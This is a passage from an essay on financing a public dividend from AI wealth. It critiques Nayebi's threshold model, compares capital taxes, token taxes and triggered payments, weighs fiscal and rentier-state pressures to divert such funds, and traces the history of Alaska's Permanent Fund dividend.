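R = γ^(1−ρ) × α^(1−ρ) × A^ρ × κ^ρ

Setting revenue equal to the transfer *b* and solving for γ gives the threshold:

required γ = [ b ÷ ( Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1−ρ) × A^ρ × κ^ρ ) ]^σ

The *A* here is general productivity, not Restrepo's price of compute. Nayebi uses these values for the United States:

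| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Transfer as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Public capture, based on the effective federal tax on company profits | 0.145 |
| c | Operating and compliance costs as a share of AI income | 0.60 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
| σ | How easily the output of one task can replace that of another | 0.66 |
| ρ | (σ − 1) ÷ σ | −0.52 |
| A | General productivity, with 2017 as 1 | 1.07 |
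| κ | Capital stock divided by yearly output | 3.3 |

The last value comes from a standard growth formula, κ = s ÷ (e^g − 1 + δ), with a savings rate *s* of 22%, productivity growth *g* of 1.1% and depreciation δ of 5.6%.

With γ at 1, automated capital earns about 14% of GDP. After costs, 40% of that remains, and the state keeps 14.5% of the remainder, or 0.8% of GDP. The transfer would cost 13.5 times as much. Raising 13.5 to the power of 0.66 gives the required γ, which is 5.6 in the central case and ranges from 4.8 to 7.6 as the cost share changes.

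If public capture rose from about 15% to 33%, the threshold would fall to 3.2. Full nationalisation would lower it further only to about 1.5, a smaller reduction for a much larger change in ownership. A transfer of 5% of GDP, about $5,500 per adult, would need a γ of 3.3 at current capture and 1.9 at one-third capture. Concentrated markets also lower the threshold, because monopoly profits give the state more to tax. Nayebi does not treat this as a case for monopoly, since customers would pay for the profits.

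### What the model leaves out

These thresholds sound within reach, but the first equation shows a problem with them. Dividing the transfer by the state's share gives the income that automated capital would have to earn:

| Transfer | Public capture | Required γ | Required income of automated capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of GDP | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% of GDP |
| 11% of GDP | 33% | 3.2 | 83% of GDP |
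| 5% of GDP | 14.5% | 3.3 | 86% of GDP |
| 5% of GDP | 33% | 1.9 | 38% of GDP |

The first row is impossible, because capital cannot earn more than the whole economy produces. Even if every dollar of GDP went to the owners of AI, the state would collect 5.8% of GDP, about half of what it needs. The formula allows this result because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed while γ rises. In the model's production function, however, the shares of capital and labour must add up to one. With these costs and current capture, no improvement in AI could finance the $12,000.

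The dividend in the last row, about $5,500 a year for each adult, is the only one that looks attainable without a transformed economy. Even that would require automated capital to earn almost as much as all American capital earns now, roughly 40% of national income, and the state to capture a third of those earnings.

A second difficulty is how AI enters the model. Nayebi assumes that tasks complement each other, so as machines improve at some tasks, the remaining human work becomes more valuable. This would normally reduce capital's share of income. Nayebi avoids this by applying γ to the weight of the automated tasks rather than to the amount of capital, arguing that γ should measure AI's productivity, not the quantity of capital. But with capital and labour held fixed, a higher γ lowers total output, which is an odd property for a measure of productivity. The claim that better AI produces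 more income to share is built into the equation.

The cost share of 60% may be too pessimistic. Nayebi bases it on estimates of OpenAI's margins and its spending on running its models. Much of that spending becomes income for the owners of chips and data centres, whom the state can also tax. If no costs were deducted, automated capital would have to earn 76% of GDP to fund the $12,000 transfer at current capture, or 33% at one-third capture. The right deduction is probably between zero and 60%.

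The share of tasks that machines can do comes from a 2023 World Economic Forum report, which predates most of what current models can do. Doubling it to 84% would halve the required γ but not change the last column of the table. The model also assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work, which makes it a stress test. It also holds capture at its assumed level however companies respond. Nayebi treats tax rates as illustrations because a higher rate raises no extra money if the profits move abroad.

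Nobody yet measures γ across the economy, so a government could not use the model to decide when to start paying. Nayebi suggests estimating γ industry by industry and treats tests of how long a task AI can complete as only an early sign. A government could use the budget equation now, by working out what share of GDP AI companies earn and what fraction of those earnings reaches the Treasury.

### Paying from capital

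In their 2026 survey, Growiec and colleagues compare ways of financing such payments instead of estimating their size. They conclude that once AI can do all essential work, only policies aimed at physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, will substantially reduce income inequality. They prefer universal basic capital, or a basic income that is funded by a tax on capital and grows with capital income.

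In Growiec and colleagues' limiting case, all income comes from capital. If the state taxes capital at a rate τ and shares the revenue equally, the variance of incomes is proportional to (1 − τ)², so a rate of 14.5% lowers the variance by 27% and a rate of 33% lowers it by 55%. This assumes that owners neither hide their capital nor move it abroad, and Growiec and colleagues expect that many countries would have to act together to prevent that.

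Other taxes do less. Because so few people own AI companies, a token tax can reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a capital tax, but its revenue would fall as income moved from software to hardware. A consumption tax falls on everyone, including the people who receive the dividend. Land cannot move abroad, but Growiec and colleagues cite work that puts natural resources' share of income below 5%. Taxing all of that income away would pay for less than half of Nayebi's transfer.

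Larsen and others propose that governments limit the production of robots and computing hardware and auction permits to build them. The revenue would fund a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to buy the permits before they built anything, so avoiding payment would be harder than under a tax on profits. But the limit would also slow the growth of the industry meant to fund the dividend.

All this favours a broad fund over a stake in one AI developer. The Sanders fund would own a half stake in the large makers of chips and robots as well as in the AI software companies. A state that owned 5% of OpenAI would depend much more on software. But the survey ranks policies without giving amounts, so it is no evidence that even the top-ranked one would replace a salary.

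### A dividend that waits for job losses

A government could also save the money until people need it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who ran for Congress as a Democrat, proposed an "AI Dividend" in April 2026 that would pay nothing until AI had disrupted the labour market. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes him comparing it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down.

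In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores describes payments that would start automatically when certain conditions held. These include a sustained fall in the share of people who work or look for work, falling pay in affected industries, and a rapid rise in productivity from AI without a matching rise in jobs. Bores wants to keep politicians from deciding when the crisis has begun. His account doesn't specify the thresholds or the amount of the payment.

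The comparison with fire insurance is misleading because the triggers apply to the economy, not to the individual. A fire policy pays the owner of the house that burned down. Under this plan, nobody receives anything until enough people have lost work or income, and the payments then go to "Americans", perhaps including those who lost nothing. The United States has fewer than 100,000 translators. If all of them lost their work, the national participation rate would move by less than 0.05 percentage points. The trigger for falling pay in particular industries might cover them, but only if the law defined an industry that narrowly.

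The national figures also change for reasons other than AI. Workforce participation falls as a population ages, and a recession could lower it too. A strict trigger would leave displaced workers waiting for payments, while a loose one would start payments that any government would find hard to stop.

Bores would fund the plan partly through a token tax on businesses' use of AI. His tax would apply to the publisher that replaces its translators, while Irwin and colleagues' token tax would exempt that publisher. But Growiec and colleagues expect this kind of revenue to fade. Bores would also make it less attractive for companies to deduct the cost of AI investments that reduce employment.

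His third source of money is warrants, which give the government the right to buy shares at a fixed price well above the current one. Suppose it held warrants on 5% of OpenAI that let it buy at a valuation of $2.5 trillion, twice the company's valuation in November 2026. The warrants would be worth nothing if the company never passed $2.5 trillion. If it reached $5 trillion, they would be worth 5% of the $2.5 trillion difference, or $125 billion. That is $365 for each American if the government paid it all out at once, or about $18 a year if it put the money in a fund and paid out 5% annually.

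Bores reasons that warrants pay off when AI companies succeed in replacing workers, which is when people need the money. But if several companies offered equally good models, competition would push their prices and profits down, and employers could replace workers cheaply without making any AI company enormously valuable. The warrants might then never pay off, even though the translator would still be out of work.

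### Reaching everyone or replacing wages

Paying only the people who lost their jobs to AI would come much closer to compensating them. If 5 million people had lost their jobs, the $350 billion from the Sanders fund would give each $70,000 a year, more than a typical salary. If 10 million had, each would get $35,000. The fund could replace half of a $60,000 salary for about 11.7 million people, roughly 7% of the American workforce.

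The advantage of targeting shrinks as more people qualify. With 50 million displaced workers, each would receive $7,000. Targeting works best when AI hurts a minority badly, as in Restrepo's abrupt transition. If nearly everyone lost their wages, a targeted payment would give each person about as much as a flat one, but people would still have to apply for it.

Somebody would also have to decide who qualifies. The translator can show her old invoices, but an employer that dismisses her may blame a weak market instead of AI. A graduate who would have become a translator has lost the same career but has no lost salary to claim. A worker who would forfeit $35,000 by taking a job at $40,000 has little reason to take it. A flat payment continues when the worker takes a job. Growiec and colleagues report that basic income experiments have generally found only limited effects on how much people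 work, though those experiments took place in economies where labour was still in demand.

In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar instead proposed taxing both tokens and computing power to fund a jobs programme modelled on Franklin Roosevelt's. At $60,000 a job, $350 billion would employ about 5.8 million people. They would receive a full salary instead of a $1,023 dividend, but pensioners, carers and children would get nothing, and the state would have to find useful work for millions of people.

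A payout can also combine a flat dividend with payments to displaced workers. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* would base the size of its transition payments on how much pay a worker had lost, how long she had held her job, how exposed her occupation was to automation and whether she had retrained, but it does not specify how to weight these factors. If the Sanders fund split its payout equally between such payments and a flat dividend, everyone would receive about $510, and 5 million displaced workers would each receive another $35,000. With 50 million displaced, the extra payment would fall to $3,500 each. To give all 50 million half of a typical salary and still pay everyone else $510, the fund would need about $33 trillion, nearly five times what Sanders expects it to hold.

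## Why a government might keep or divert the money

A government with $350 billion a year to pay out would have other uses for the money, and some could become urgent if AI reduced revenue from wage taxes.

### How much governments rely on taxing work

The US government collected $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). Individual income taxes raised $2.66 trillion, and payroll taxes, which mainly fund pensions and health care for older people, raised $1.75 trillion. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, attribute about a fifth of the income tax to business and investment income and most of the rest to wages and pensions. On that basis, taxes on work came to about $3.9 trillion, or roughly three quarters of federal revenue. The tax on company profits raised $452 billion, less than 9%.

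Many other rich countries tax consumption more heavily, but personal income taxes and social security contributions still make up about half of tax revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine on how governments and companies might treat people once AI can do their jobs.

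An unmarried translator who earns $60,000 pays roughly $5,000 in federal income tax, and she and her employer together pay about $9,200 in payroll taxes. If she loses her job to AI and finds no other, the Treasury loses about $14,000 a year, enough to pay the $1,023 dividend to nearly 14 people.

Official forecasts do not include such a shift. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that wages and salaries will stay at about 42% of GDP until 2036. It projects that the budget will still worsen, because payroll taxes stay at 5.7% of GDP while spending on Social Security and Medicare, the programmes they mainly support, grows from 8.5% to 10.1%.

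### If taxes on wages fell by a fifth

A 20% fall in payroll tax revenue would cost the US government $350 billion a year, the same amount the Sanders fund would pay out. If revenue from income tax on wages also fell 20%, the total loss would be about $775 billion a year, more than twice the dividend.

Some of the lost wages would become company profits, which the government taxes more lightly. The CBO figures for 2025 imply that it collects about 30 cents on each dollar of wages and 13 cents on each dollar of domestic company profits. If a fifth of all wages, about $2.6 trillion, became profit, the government would collect about $340 billion in company tax, $435 billion less than it would have collected on the wages. Keeping the whole dividend pool would still leave Congress $85 billion short.

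The gap might be smaller than this, because shareholders would pay some tax on their gains. The fund should grow if AI companies make money by replacing workers. If it doubled in value, the pool would be $700 billion. But the government would also have to pay unemployment benefits to people who used to pay taxes.

Tax revenue from companies does not always rise with their profits either. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) shows that company tax receipts fell by 30% in the first eight months of the 2026 fiscal year, to $210 billion, even though company income had risen. In 2025, during the AI boom, Congress had passed a law letting companies deduct more of the cost of certain investments from their taxable income. AI companies were spending heavily on data centres and were probably among the main beneficiaries.

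Some economists doubt that the problem will arise. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2026), a think tank in Washington, calls a lasting collapse of the tax base highly unlikely, because most displaced workers will move into new occupations. It wants governments to support retraining and leave the tax base alone. It also built a model of how far labour's share of income would have to fall before tax revenue actually dropped. The basic relationship is:

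labour tax revenue = average tax rate × labour's share of income × GDP

If labour's share falls by 20%, revenue stays the same as long as GDP grows by 25%. That would take more than twelve years at the 1.8% annual growth that CBO forecasts, but AI might produce that growth much sooner. Restrepo's result that workers' total earnings hold up also suggests that revenue need not fall, and Korinek and Lockwood accept that those earnings could rise even as their share of output falls. However, Irwin and colleagues cite a study by Casas and Torres which found that government revenue falls as automation increases.

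Constant revenue would not be enough for long, however. In an economy that had grown by 25%, teachers and nurses would expect higher pay, and new pensions would rise with average wages. A government whose main source of revenue had not grown would look for money elsewhere, and a dividend fund would be an obvious place to look.

The switch to consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend would also reduce what a dividend could buy. They estimate that raising all American tax revenue this way, including state and local revenue, would require a tax of about 37.5% on top of the price. At that rate, a $1,023 dividend would buy goods that cost $744 before tax, so the government would recover $279 without changing the payout rule. The end of wage taxes would benefit workers but not someone who lived on the dividend.

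### Debt and interchangeable money

The US government already spends far more than it collects. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) puts spending at $7.40 trillion and revenue at $5.40 trillion. *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026) reports a deficit of $409 billion for October alone, more than the Sanders fund would pay out in a year.

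Interest is a growing part of the problem. *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (Ma, 2026) puts net interest at $1.05 trillion for fiscal 2026, three times the dividend pool and 3.2% of GDP. Ten-year interest rates have risen above 5%, about a percentage point above CBO's forecast. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, expects interest to reach 5.9% of GDP if that gap persists.

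A government in deficit has to borrow to replace any money it gives away. Borrowing $350 billion at 5% to fund one year's dividend adds $17.5 billion to the yearly interest bill. After ten years of dividends, the extra interest would be at least $175 billion a year, half the annual cost of the dividend.

The Treasury might also want to sell the fund. According to Ma, more than $10 trillion of public debt falls due within a year, and the government will have to borrow again to repay it. If it sold the $7 trillion fund instead of borrowing that much at 5%, it would save $350 billion a year in interest, as much as the dividend costs. A sale on that scale would drive down the price of the shares, but a finance minister could still make a respectable argument for it. Keeping the fund would earn $210 billion a year more than selling it would save if AI shares returned 8% a year, but $70 billion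 less if they returned 4%.

A government can also offset a dividend by cutting other payments, so people can receive the dividend in full and be little or no better off. The US government spent $225 billion in 2025 on tax credits that it pays out even to families who owe no income tax. If Congress paid the dividend but cut these credits, a family of four that gained $4,100 in dividends and lost $4,000 in credits would be only $100 better off. An audit of the dividend fund alone would find nothing wrong, because no money would have been taken from it.

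### Lawful diversion and corruption

Some diversions would be sensible, as the one in Athens probably was. Congress might send the pool to the 5 million people who had lost the most work, or spend it on hospitals during a pandemic. Citizens have less reason to complain if they knew where the money was going and could have refused, especially if the new use helped them more than cash would have. Legality alone doesn't justify a diversion, because a legislature can lawfully give the money to its donors.

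Corrupt officials use public money for private gain. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog write, in a study quoted by Drago and Laine, that the president's small circle controls access to Equatorial Guinea's oil wealth.

An investment fund also gives officials ways to steal that are harder to detect. They could have it pay $2 billion for a friend's AI company that is worth $500 million. The $1.5 billion loss would look like an ordinary bad investment, and at a 5% payout it would reduce each American's dividend by 22 cents a year. The translator loses the same amount whether Congress spends her dividend on hospitals or an official steals it. But she can vote against her representative if she objects to the spending, while she may never find out about the theft.

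### Who would fight over the money

Even an honest government would hear more from some claimants than from others. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose Congress lowered the Sanders fund's payout from 5% to 4.5% and gave the money to fifty hospital chains. Each chain would gain $700 million a year, enough to justify a large lobbying budget, while each citizen would lose $102, too little to make lobbying worthwhile.

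But a large group of recipients can have political power when each payment is large. About 70 million Americans receive Social Security, at an average of more than $22,000 a year. Retired people vote in large numbers, and politicians are reluctant to cut their benefits. The Sanders dividend would be less than a twentieth as large. A bigger dividend would probably have more determined defenders, but there would also be more money for others to try to divert.

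Short terms of office make it harder to leave money in a fund. Members of the US House of Representatives face an election every two years, and much of a fund's benefit arrives long after that. Korinek and Lockwood analyse how fast a state should draw on such wealth in a model of a distant future where AI systems own all the capital and people live on a tax on it:

best yearly tax rate = 1 − β

β is the value people place on next year's well-being compared with this year's. If β is 0.96, the state should take 4% of the capital each year. A government that looked only a few years ahead might act as if β were 0.8 and take 20%.

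Capital that would grow by 20% a year untaxed would still grow by about 15% under the patient government, but would shrink by 4% under the impatient one. The impatient government would pay people five times as much as the patient one in the first year, but less than it nine years later. By then, most of the politicians responsible would have left office.

Politicians may therefore promise too much as well as pay too little. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Ma reports, President Trump called for a $5,000 "dividend" check to Americans if Republicans won. Sending one to everybody would have cost $1.7 trillion, nearly as much as that year's entire deficit. No AI fund or other pool of public wealth backed the promise, so the government would have borrowed the money.

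Later governments need not keep any of these promises. A later Congress can repeal any ordinary law, so it could repeal the triggers for Bores's automatic payments once it saw the cost.

### When a government would keep paying

These pressures come down to a simple condition. A government keeps paying as long as

political cost of cutting the dividend > value of the money elsewhere

Both sides measure what matters to the people in power, which may differ from what is good for the country. An elected government could measure both in votes. Suppose lowering the payout to 4.5% would lose the governing party 300,000 votes, and spending the $35 billion on hospitals would win it 200,000. The government would then leave the dividend alone. In a recession, spending the same money on unemployment benefits might win 500,000 votes, so the government would make the cut. For a corrupt official, the value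 of the money elsewhere is whatever he can keep.

The condition applies to each cut separately, so a government may trim a dividend that it would not risk abolishing. Few people would change their vote over a loss of $102, but many might over a loss of $1,023. A series of small cuts is therefore more likely than one large cut.

AI would make cutting the dividend both politically riskier and more tempting. People who had lost their wages would depend on the dividend and fight harder to keep it, while a government that had lost labour tax revenue would have more need of the money elsewhere. It is hard to say in advance which effect would be stronger, but it would probably depend on how many people had come to rely on the payment. A more pessimistic possibility is that citizens would lose any power to punish a government for cutting it.

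### Rentier states

The pessimistic argument starts from why states became more responsive to their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states changed because they needed people's labour, taxes and military service. States built schools to get productive workers and extended political rights to get loyal armies.

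A rentier state gets much of its revenue from a resource such as oil, so it depends less on taxing its citizens. Drago and Laine estimate that Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its state revenue from oil. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money, and rulers can use the oil income to keep the army and wealthy families loyal. Countries rich in resources have often grown more slowly and remained poorer than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

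Some scholars expect such rulers to buy popularity with generous welfare, and others expect them to neglect everybody outside the elite. Eibl and Hertog found an example of each. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person per year between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

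Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion early in his reign, so neglecting the public would have been dangerous. This fits the condition for paying, except that a ruler who cuts payments risks a revolt instead of an election loss.

Other evidence suggests that the resource curse depends on what a country was like before it became rich. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The usual example is Norway, which was an established democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil.

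Some researchers doubt that the curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for resource income to make them more authoritarian. Simple comparisons between countries can wrongly blame oil for bad government when bad government ruined a country's other industries and left it dependent on oil.

For the United States or Britain, this evidence is fairly reassuring. Both were democracies long before AI, and neither is close to being a rentier state. The Sanders payout would equal about 6% of federal revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the mix of government revenue is coming to resemble an oil state's. By that measure, the United States has recently moved the other way, since company taxes fell from 8.6% of federal revenue in 2025 to 5.7% in the first eight months of fiscal 2026.

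### Whether AI would be worse than oil

Drago and Laine believe that AI would be worse for citizens than oil. They argue that powerful organisations look after people for two reasons: people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. AI that could do every job would remove the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a state that expected no taxes from the pupils would have less reason to fund the school. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

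Oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies, but AI might do much of that work too. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives a government some reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them. Kulveit and colleagues add that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. A government with automated security forces would not face that risk, and with good enough surveillance it could stop a protest before it began. Oman's people got hospitals partly because they could rebel, but Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would work against a state with AI.

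Competition between states could push even a well-meaning government to spend less on its people. If one country used its AI revenue to pay a dividend and its rival spent the same money on computing power, the first might fall behind. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient weapons to show that technology can change who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate everybody else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist such pressures, but expect incentives to matter more in the long run.

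A dividend might even leave people richer than they are today but with less influence over how their country is run. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state gains economic leverage over people who depend on it for their income. The translator could once go on strike or move to another employer. If she lives on a dividend, she has no work to withhold, and a government that wanted to silence her could threaten to stop the payment.

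Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Acting early would help only if a later government with worse incentives would find the law hard to repeal.

The argument's weak point is that a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may still need their votes. A democracy could stop paying the dividend only if politicians found a way around elections or voters stopped punishing them for cuts. AI might make either of these more likely, but replacing workers does not by itself cause them.

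### Transfers to people who do not work

Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that almost every developed country already makes large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly, even though their labour has little market value. Social Security and Medicare cost the US government about $2.6 trillion in 2025, seven times what the Sanders fund would pay out.

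Trammell and Ho think an arrangement like this could last indefinitely. If a rich citizen cheats on his taxes today, other rich citizens in effect organise against him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay. They pay their own share because they would be punished in the same way if they didn't. None of this requires the recipients of the transfers to work. But Trammell and Ho understand why people might want a firmer guarantee than relying on the wealthy to keep cooperating. They also take seriously the view that democracy and the welfare state grew partly because industry needed educated workers, who could then organise and strike.

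Pensioners are an imperfect precedent for people displaced by AI. Most of them paid payroll taxes for decades, and younger workers support their pensions partly because they expect to receive one. People who have never been able to work are a closer comparison. In the United States, they can receive Supplemental Security Income, which pays at most about $1,000 a month and only to people with very little money. The average retired worker gets about twice that from Social Security. So a rich democracy supports people who have never contributed, though less generously than those who have.

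Displaced workers would have the advantage of numbers, which people unable to work have never had. If most adults lived mainly on a dividend, a party that proposed to cut it would threaten the income of most voters. But most people work in existing welfare states, so the history of those states does not show whether voters could keep control of a government that did not need their labour, taxes or military service.

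Evidence from democracies that come to rely less on labour taxes could help decide between the two views. If Drago and Laine are right, spending on schools and benefits should shrink as those taxes become less important, even where voters object. If Trammell and Ho are right, that spending should be maintained as long as voters can remove a government that cuts it. Norway is only a partial test, because it gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and still taxes wages heavily. Alaska comes closer to a full test, because it has free elections, no state income tax and a dividend that its politicians have repeatedly cut.

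## Alaska's dividend since 1982

Alaska's state budget in 1969 was $124 million. In fiscal 1981 the state received $3.7 billion from oil, which was 89% of its revenue and $13,632 for each adult. State law has a formula for the dividend, but in 2025 and 2026 the legislature paid only about a quarter of the formula amount.

### The 1976 amendment

Most of the thinking behind the dividend came from Jay Hammond, a fisherman and pilot whom Alaskans elected governor in 1974. In the 1960s he had managed Bristol Bay Borough, a poor district where 97% of the income from salmon fishing went to people who lived elsewhere. In *Diapering the Devil* (2012), a memoir published after his death, Hammond describes proposing a 3% tax on the catch to finance an investment fund that would pay residents a dividend. Voters rejected the tax twice and accepted it only when he offered to abolish property tax on homes.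 Most of the money then went to local government, which spent it on a high school and a sewer system, but also on an $81,000 salary for the borough manager, a job that had paid Hammond $6,000.

Oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for leases at Prudhoe Bay, and the legislature quickly spent it. As governor, Hammond wanted to put half of the state's oil revenue into a fund. The legislature agreed to a quarter and left out the severance tax, a tax on extracted oil that made up about half of that revenue. Hammond vetoed the legislature's first bill because he expected later politicians to raid a fund created by ordinary law. He held out for a constitutional amendment, which voters approved in 1976.

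The amendment requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease payments and similar receipts into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may use the principal only for investments that produce income, so spending it would take another constitutional amendment. The income goes into the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". The amendment doesn't mention a dividend. Hammond wanted to include one but knew the legislature would never pass it.

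Alaska needed an amendment because its constitution forbids the legislature to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The constitution's framers had called this practice "a fiscal evil" because it takes spending decisions away from the current legislature and governor. The 1976 amendment clearly made an exception for money going into the fund, but it was uncertain for 41 years whether the exception also covered money coming out.

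The first of several reasons Hammond listed for wanting a dividend was to protect the fund. He hoped to create "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would resist politicians' attempts to use the fund in ways that reduced the payment. Otherwise, he thought, small groups would win favours at everyone else's expense. His example was a programme of cheap state loans that cost more in one year than the dividend did, although only 6% of Alaskans received a loan.

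He also learned that people have to notice the money. Early in his term he had doubled the state's tax on natural gas and given each resident a $150 credit against income tax. Almost nobody remembered the credit, so he decided that any future dividend should arrive as a cheque.

Voters in 1976 heard a different case for the fund. In *Bull feathers, Jay Hammond and the purpose of the Permanent Fund*, the journalist Dermot Cole quotes a newspaper column in which Hammond compared the fund to putting away cash for rainy days. A government that later used the fund to cover a deficit could fairly claim to be using it as Hammond had described.

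### *Zobel v. Williams*

The legislature passed the first dividend law in 1980. It would have paid adults $50 for each year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959, so someone who had been there from the start would have received $1,050 and a one-year resident $50. Ron and Penny Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, challenged the law in court.

The state argued that the law encouraged people to stay, encouraged careful management of the fund, and rewarded residents for their past contributions. On management, it reasoned that if Alaskans expected to share the income equally with a much larger population in twenty years, they would want the fund to pay out as much as possible now, even if that meant riskier investments. A payment that grew with each year of residence would give them a reason to be patient.

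In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Alaska's law violated equal protection by paying larger dividends to longer-term residents. It reasoned that extra money for years before 1980 could not encourage anyone to stay or make the fund's management more careful, because those years were already over. It also held that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate state purpose, and warned that allowing it for dividends might let states set university fees or taxes by length of residence. The Court did not decide whether Alaska could have counted only the years after 1980.

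The legislature replaced the plan with equal payments, and in 1982 the state sent $1,000 each to 470,897 people, including children. Hammond was so unhappy with the ruling that he considered vetoing the new plan. He later accepted that the new plan had probably protected the fund better, because it had created many more recipients.

### How the formula works

The legal formula has three steps, which combine into one equation:

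dividend = (0.21 × net income over five years × 0.5 − costs) ÷ number of recipients

The state first calculates 21% of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years, which is slightly more than one average year's income. Half of this amount goes to dividends. The state then subtracts administrative and other costs and divides the rest equally among everyone who qualifies, which generally means having lived in Alaska for the whole of the previous calendar year.

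The figures for 2016 show how this works. The legislature planned to transfer $1.362 billion to the dividend account, which implies that the fund had earned about $12.97 billion over five years:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net income over five years | $12.97 billion |
| 21% of that | $2.724 billion |
| Half, for dividends | $1.362 billion |
| After about $43 million of costs | $1.319 billion |
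| Divided among 638,178 recipients | $2,066 each |

The five-year total takes a long time to recover from a bad year. According to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, the dividend fell from $2,069 in 2008 to $878 in 2012, because the calculation still included losses from the financial crisis. It returned to $2,072 in 2015.

### The 2016 veto and the court's ruling

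Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. Hammond called the repeal "the most stupid thing we could do" and regretted not vetoing it. He thought politicians would spend more freely once they no longer had to tax voters, and that the fund would be in danger when the oil money ran short.

The price of oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in 2014 to less than $30 in early 2016, which left the state with a large deficit. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the dividend transfer from $1.362 billion to $696 million. The legislature needed three quarters of its members to override the veto and did not hold a vote. Each recipient got $1,022 instead of about $2,066.

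Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called this by far his most difficult decision as governor, but said it was necessary if there were to be any future dividends. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators, Rick Halford and Clem Tillion, sued to reverse it. Tillion had been president of the state senate in 1980 and helped Hammond force the first dividend law through.

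The plaintiffs argued that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the legislature to send the fund's income to the dividend automatically, with no yearly vote and nothing for the governor to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), holding that the 1976 amendment let the state reserve money for the fund but did not let it reserve the fund's income for any purpose. The judges found no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had intended such a large change, and Hammond's own column before the vote had told Alaskans that the legislature could appropriate the income. The legislature had also voted on the transfer every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this problem.

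The court concluded that the dividend must "compete for annual legislative funding" like other state programs. The formula is still law, but neither the legislature nor the governor has to follow it.

### Bargaining over the payment

In 2017 the legislature set the dividend at $1,100 instead of following the formula. Alaska Dispatch News (2017) calculated that the formula would have produced about $2,350. State officials had not worked out the figure because they no longer needed it, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017).

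In 2018 the legislature passed a law that limits how much it can take from the fund's earnings each year. The limit is now 5% of the fund's average value over five years, and the money can pay for both dividends and government services. The law does not set how much goes to each, and it did not repeal the old dividend formula. Every year, if legislators stay within the limit and pay the dividend the formula requires, they have too little left to keep paying for services.

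Mike Dunleavy became governor that year after promising to restore the full dividend. In 2019 he vetoed hundreds of millions of dollars of spending, including $130 million for the state university, though the legislature restored much of the money. Opponents campaigned to remove him from office and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but never forced a vote. Dunleavy later proposed splitting the yearly draw equally between dividends and government. In 2021 the legislature's chief budget analyst estimated that this would leave the state about $500 million short even if oil prices stayed high, the Juneau Empire reported.

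The legislature paid $3,284 in 2022, including $662 that it called energy relief. That was an election year, and the war in Ukraine had raised the price of oil. The payment fell to $1,312 the next year. In 2025 it was $1,000, and Fortune (2025) reports that the formula would have given about $3,800. Legislators argued that they could afford only $1,000 if they were also to increase school funding and avoid drawing too much from savings.

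*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) reports the latest payment. The formula would have produced at least as much in 2026 as in 2025, because the fund's record income that year replaced a smaller figure in the five-year total.

| Year | Under the formula | Actual dividend | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $2,070 | $1,022 | 49% |
| 2017 | about $2,350 | $1,100 | 47% |
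| 2025 | about $3,800 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | at least about $3,800 | $1,000, plus $200 energy relief | about 26%, or 32% with the relief |

The dividend in 2025 and 2026 was the same in dollars as the first one in 1982, although American prices had more than tripled.

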